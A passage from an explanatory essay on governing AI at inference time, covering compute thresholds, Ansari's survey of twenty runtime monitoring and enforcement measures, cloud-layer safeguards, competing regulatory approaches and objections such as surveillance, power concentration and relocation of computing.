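It would then perform like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute was well below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is rough, and Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference eventually stop helping, although developers were quickly finding better ones.

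A law could count inference compute too, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. The paper cites a report that developers were using about four times as much compute for inference as for training. Ord warns that if a threshold included inference, the same weights would be above it when a user let the model reason for an hour and below it when the user wanted a quick reply, so the threshold would regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, but admits that this would be more complicated and leave more borderline cases.

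Heavier inference also means that anyone offering a capable model to many people needs more hardware. If each answer took 100 times as much computing, answering a million questions a day would require 5,800 H100s and about 7.4 megawatts, instead of 58 chips and 74 kilowatts. The operator would leave a much larger trail of chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices. Someone with stolen or open weights could answer only a hundredth as many questions with the same chips.

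Ord is less hopeful about what governments would see, because inference is easy to spread over many sites. Monitoring the largest data centers would then become a worse way to keep track of the most capable models. Total demand for chips can still rise while each site stays modest, so a regulator would have to add up records from many sites.

Small-scale use would remain hard to detect. Even at 10,000 times the normal computing per answer, those 58 chips could handle 100 questions a day. That is far too few for a chatbot company but might be plenty for a group looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software.

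Developers can also use heavy inference to train the next model. They have one model reason at length, then distill its answers into a new model that gives them directly. They can then repeat the process with the new model, starting from a higher level. DeepMind used a cycle like this for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Within 72 hours, it could win 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In 2025, Ord wasn't sure that language models could improve in the same way for long.

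If they can, a developer's best model may be far ahead of anything the public has used. Ord says that the EU threshold brings oversight only when a developer deploys the model, and recommends requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans. But Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the EU AI Act covers most AI that companies use internally. Ansari adds that, even then, nobody has worked out in detail what the duties would require while a model is running.

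### Twenty ways to control AI while it runs

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to set out what regulators could do at this stage. It covers 20 measures: six for monitoring, seven for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. Ansari drew on academic papers and documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS published by May 2026, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

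| Rating | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Currently deployable (15) | Counting tokens; counting reasoning tokens separately; recording which region served a request; tracing requests to accounts; signing an agent's tool calls; reporting test results; logging the sources a model retrieved; showing its reasoning; licensing access; filtering outputs; keeping inference in a chosen region; limiting each customer's rate of use; restricting an agent's actions; isolating its tools; suspending service |
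| Near-term, in about 2 to 3 years (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; proving that a model ran on protected hardware |
| Requires research and development, about 5 to 10 years (2) | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative (1) | Using the power or cost of each answer as a signal for regulators |

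"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology, often for billing or preventing abuse. It doesn't mean that a regulator could trust the results. Every provider can report how its model did on a safety test, for example, but none offers proof that it ran the test as described.

A second person rated seven of the measures, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. This is decent agreement, but the sample is small. Ansari also searched the providers' documentation for keywords instead of reading all of it, so the ratings may miss limits described elsewhere in it.

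Ansari then judged each measure against 12 kinds of opponent, who differed in their resources and in whether they developed, deployed, used or retrained the model. Thirteen measures were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Ansari rated none adequate against a state that deployed the model on its own hardware, and rated 17 inadequate. Most of the measures depend on an honest operator. Here the operator is the state itself, which won't send accurate token counts to a foreign regulator if it wants to hide what its model is doing. Ansari made these judgments without a second rater, but the explanation is convincing.

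Keeping inference in a chosen region is the measure that comes closest to controlling where AI runs. Ansari considers it a central tool in three of four settings: national regulation, agreements between countries, and conditions that cloud platforms set for their customers. It is not central in the fourth, voluntary industry commitments, because companies can't create or enforce legal borders. No other measure is central in more than two settings.

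The technology behind this measure is weaker than its rating suggests. Providers' records show the region where a request arrived or where the software sent it, but they don't prove which chip did the work. When the Irish firm chooses "Frankfurt", it is trusting the cloud company's configuration and records. Ansari therefore says that regional limits depend on separate evidence of where the chips are. The location checks that Congress is considering might eventually supply some of that evidence.

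### When layers help each other, and when they conflict

When Anthropic's models run on Google's cloud service, Google adds a safeguard to Anthropic's own filters by checking the images users send for suspected child sexual abuse material. Google can do this because the images pass through its machines. Its check may catch an image that Anthropic's filters miss, and a customer can't avoid Google's check by persuading the model to ignore its training.

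In the same service, logs that help investigate misuse also make foreign access to prompts more likely. Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for some of Anthropic's most capable models, whatever Anthropic's own data retention policy. These logs help Google investigate customers who use a model to attack other people's computers. But if the Lyon assistant used one of those models, Google would hold 60 days of questions about patients, and a US court could order it to produce them.

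The hospital could avoid the logs by running a model in its own basement. But then neither Google nor the developer would notice if a criminal used the model with a stolen password, and the developer would have to trust the hospital not to leak the weights. Protected hardware might eventually ease this conflict. A classifier could read each prompt inside the protected area and send out an alarm without a copy of the text. A regulator would need proof that the right classifier was running, and Ansari thinks providers need another two or three years to offer it with their models. Until then, a hospital should probably decide which risk worries it more before choosing where to run the assistant.

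### Compute, developers, uses or resilience?

People who agree that AI needs some control still disagree about where most of the effort should go.

Supporters of compute-centered governance want to use computing hardware to find and influence the most powerful AI before it causes harm. Sastry and colleagues claim less for this approach than critics sometimes suggest. They want it used only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance, and they recommend periodically reviewing the list of controlled technology. They also acknowledge that some specialized models, including some for military use, could be dangerous despite needing little computing. Better algorithms will probably increase the number of such models, since they reduce the computing needed for any given ability.

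Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want the law to apply to large developers as companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They criticize a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, for covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released around the same time, was almost certainly trained with less than that, yet it beat many larger models at coding and mathematics.

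They compare developers to banks. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A hosted model is like the financial product, because its safety depends on what the developer keeps doing. A rule for companies could require regular reports on new capabilities, a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or outside audits. It would apply to a training run whether the company used one data center or four.

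A developer might try to split its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies could train a leading model that the trick would be obvious. They say they have no very good answer to the objection that models well behind the leaders may become dangerous. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B, for instance, would almost certainly not have met the spending trigger.

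Some US law already puts duties on developers. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act took effect in 2026, while the Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from an advocacy group, points out that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The group wants a binding federal law, so it has reason to stress the gap, but a duty to publish a safety plan is weaker than a duty to have an adequate one.

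Supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment and the law to apply where AI affects people. Such rules can cover a bank's lending decisions or a doctor's prescriptions without anyone needing to know where the model runs. Many harmful uses are already illegal.

The approach can also become very broad. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI affecting access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A narrower bill could avoid that result, but redrafting is less likely to resolve their other objection, that users are badly placed to discover whether training has left a model with a tendency to deceive them.

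**Resilience.** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore look beyond making models safe and stopping their spread, and want resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, to become central. They call it the most neglected defense today. For example, if anyone can run a model that finds software flaws, a hospital is safer when it installs updates quickly and can work from paper records for a day.

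Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that we should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, and not as a separate species. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues still expect people and organizations to set the pace of change more than AI's abilities do, which would give hospitals and other institutions some time to prepare.

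Resilience addresses the open-weight problem better than any control over location, because it doesn't require finding the person running the model. But preparation is slow, and it can't repair every kind of harm. It can help a hospital recover from a computer attack, but it can't undo a foreign government's access to a patient's medical record. Kapoor and colleagues call for a broad mix of defenses, so their view is compatible with location rules in cases where those rules work. Ball and Ramakrishnan also support large investments in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous models spread, though they would regulate developers first.

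### Objections to place as a point of control

Surveillance is a greater worry for inference than for training. A record of a training run mostly reveals what a company is doing, while a record of prompts can reveal that a particular person is ill, pregnant or looking for a divorce lawyer. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as GDPR would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement might need.

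Supporters can reply that many controls don't require anyone to read prompts. A host can count chips, limit a customer's total use or keep a workload in Germany without knowing what the doctor asked. This is a good reply for rules about scale and territory, but not for rules about content.

A second objection is that controlling where AI runs gives more power to those who already have the machines. Few countries have hardware for training, and Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim authority over most of the world's computing. If hosts must decide who may run what, a few governments and companies gain influence over everyone else's hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties. The cost of checking customers may also push small hosts out of business, leaving even fewer companies in charge.

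Sastry and colleagues, who share this worry, recommend limits on officials' powers and fair procedures for using them. Requiring several parties to approve a risky training run would also keep any government from deciding alone. Supporters can add that the companies are already powerful, and that public rules might restrain them more than private terms of service do.

Ansari instead replies that most countries have no leading developers and can't govern training, so only rules about deployed AI give them much influence. This is true of a country like Brazil, which has data centers and a large market. Such rules give less influence to a country with no AI chips and few paying customers, whose government can neither inspect the machines nor persuade a developer to change its product.

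The objection about power is strongest against controls that let someone switch off AI in another country, and weaker against controls that only keep records. A government could still use a registry of chips to bully its neighbors, but it couldn't use one to shut down the AI assistants in their hospitals during a trade dispute.

The last objection is that customers will move their computing elsewhere. Ansari's April paper notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several providers or countries. The Irish firm can move its assistant by changing one setting, so a strict German rule might send ordinary inference abroad, and German hosts would lose the business without anyone being safer.

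Banks faced the same problem with money laundering. Governments dealt with it by agreeing on common standards, which now cover more than 200 countries and territories, and by sharing information about suspicious payments. Building that system took about thirty years. Ansari warns that rules for inference will face similar evasion, with no comparable system to contain it.

Moving is much harder for an operator with 58,000 chips, because it needs a new site, permits and a large power connection. Rules based on where computing runs are therefore more likely to work for big clusters than for ordinary services. For those services, a government that can't get other countries to cooperate needs a rule that still applies when the server moves, such as one based on the company's nationality or on where people use the AI's answers.
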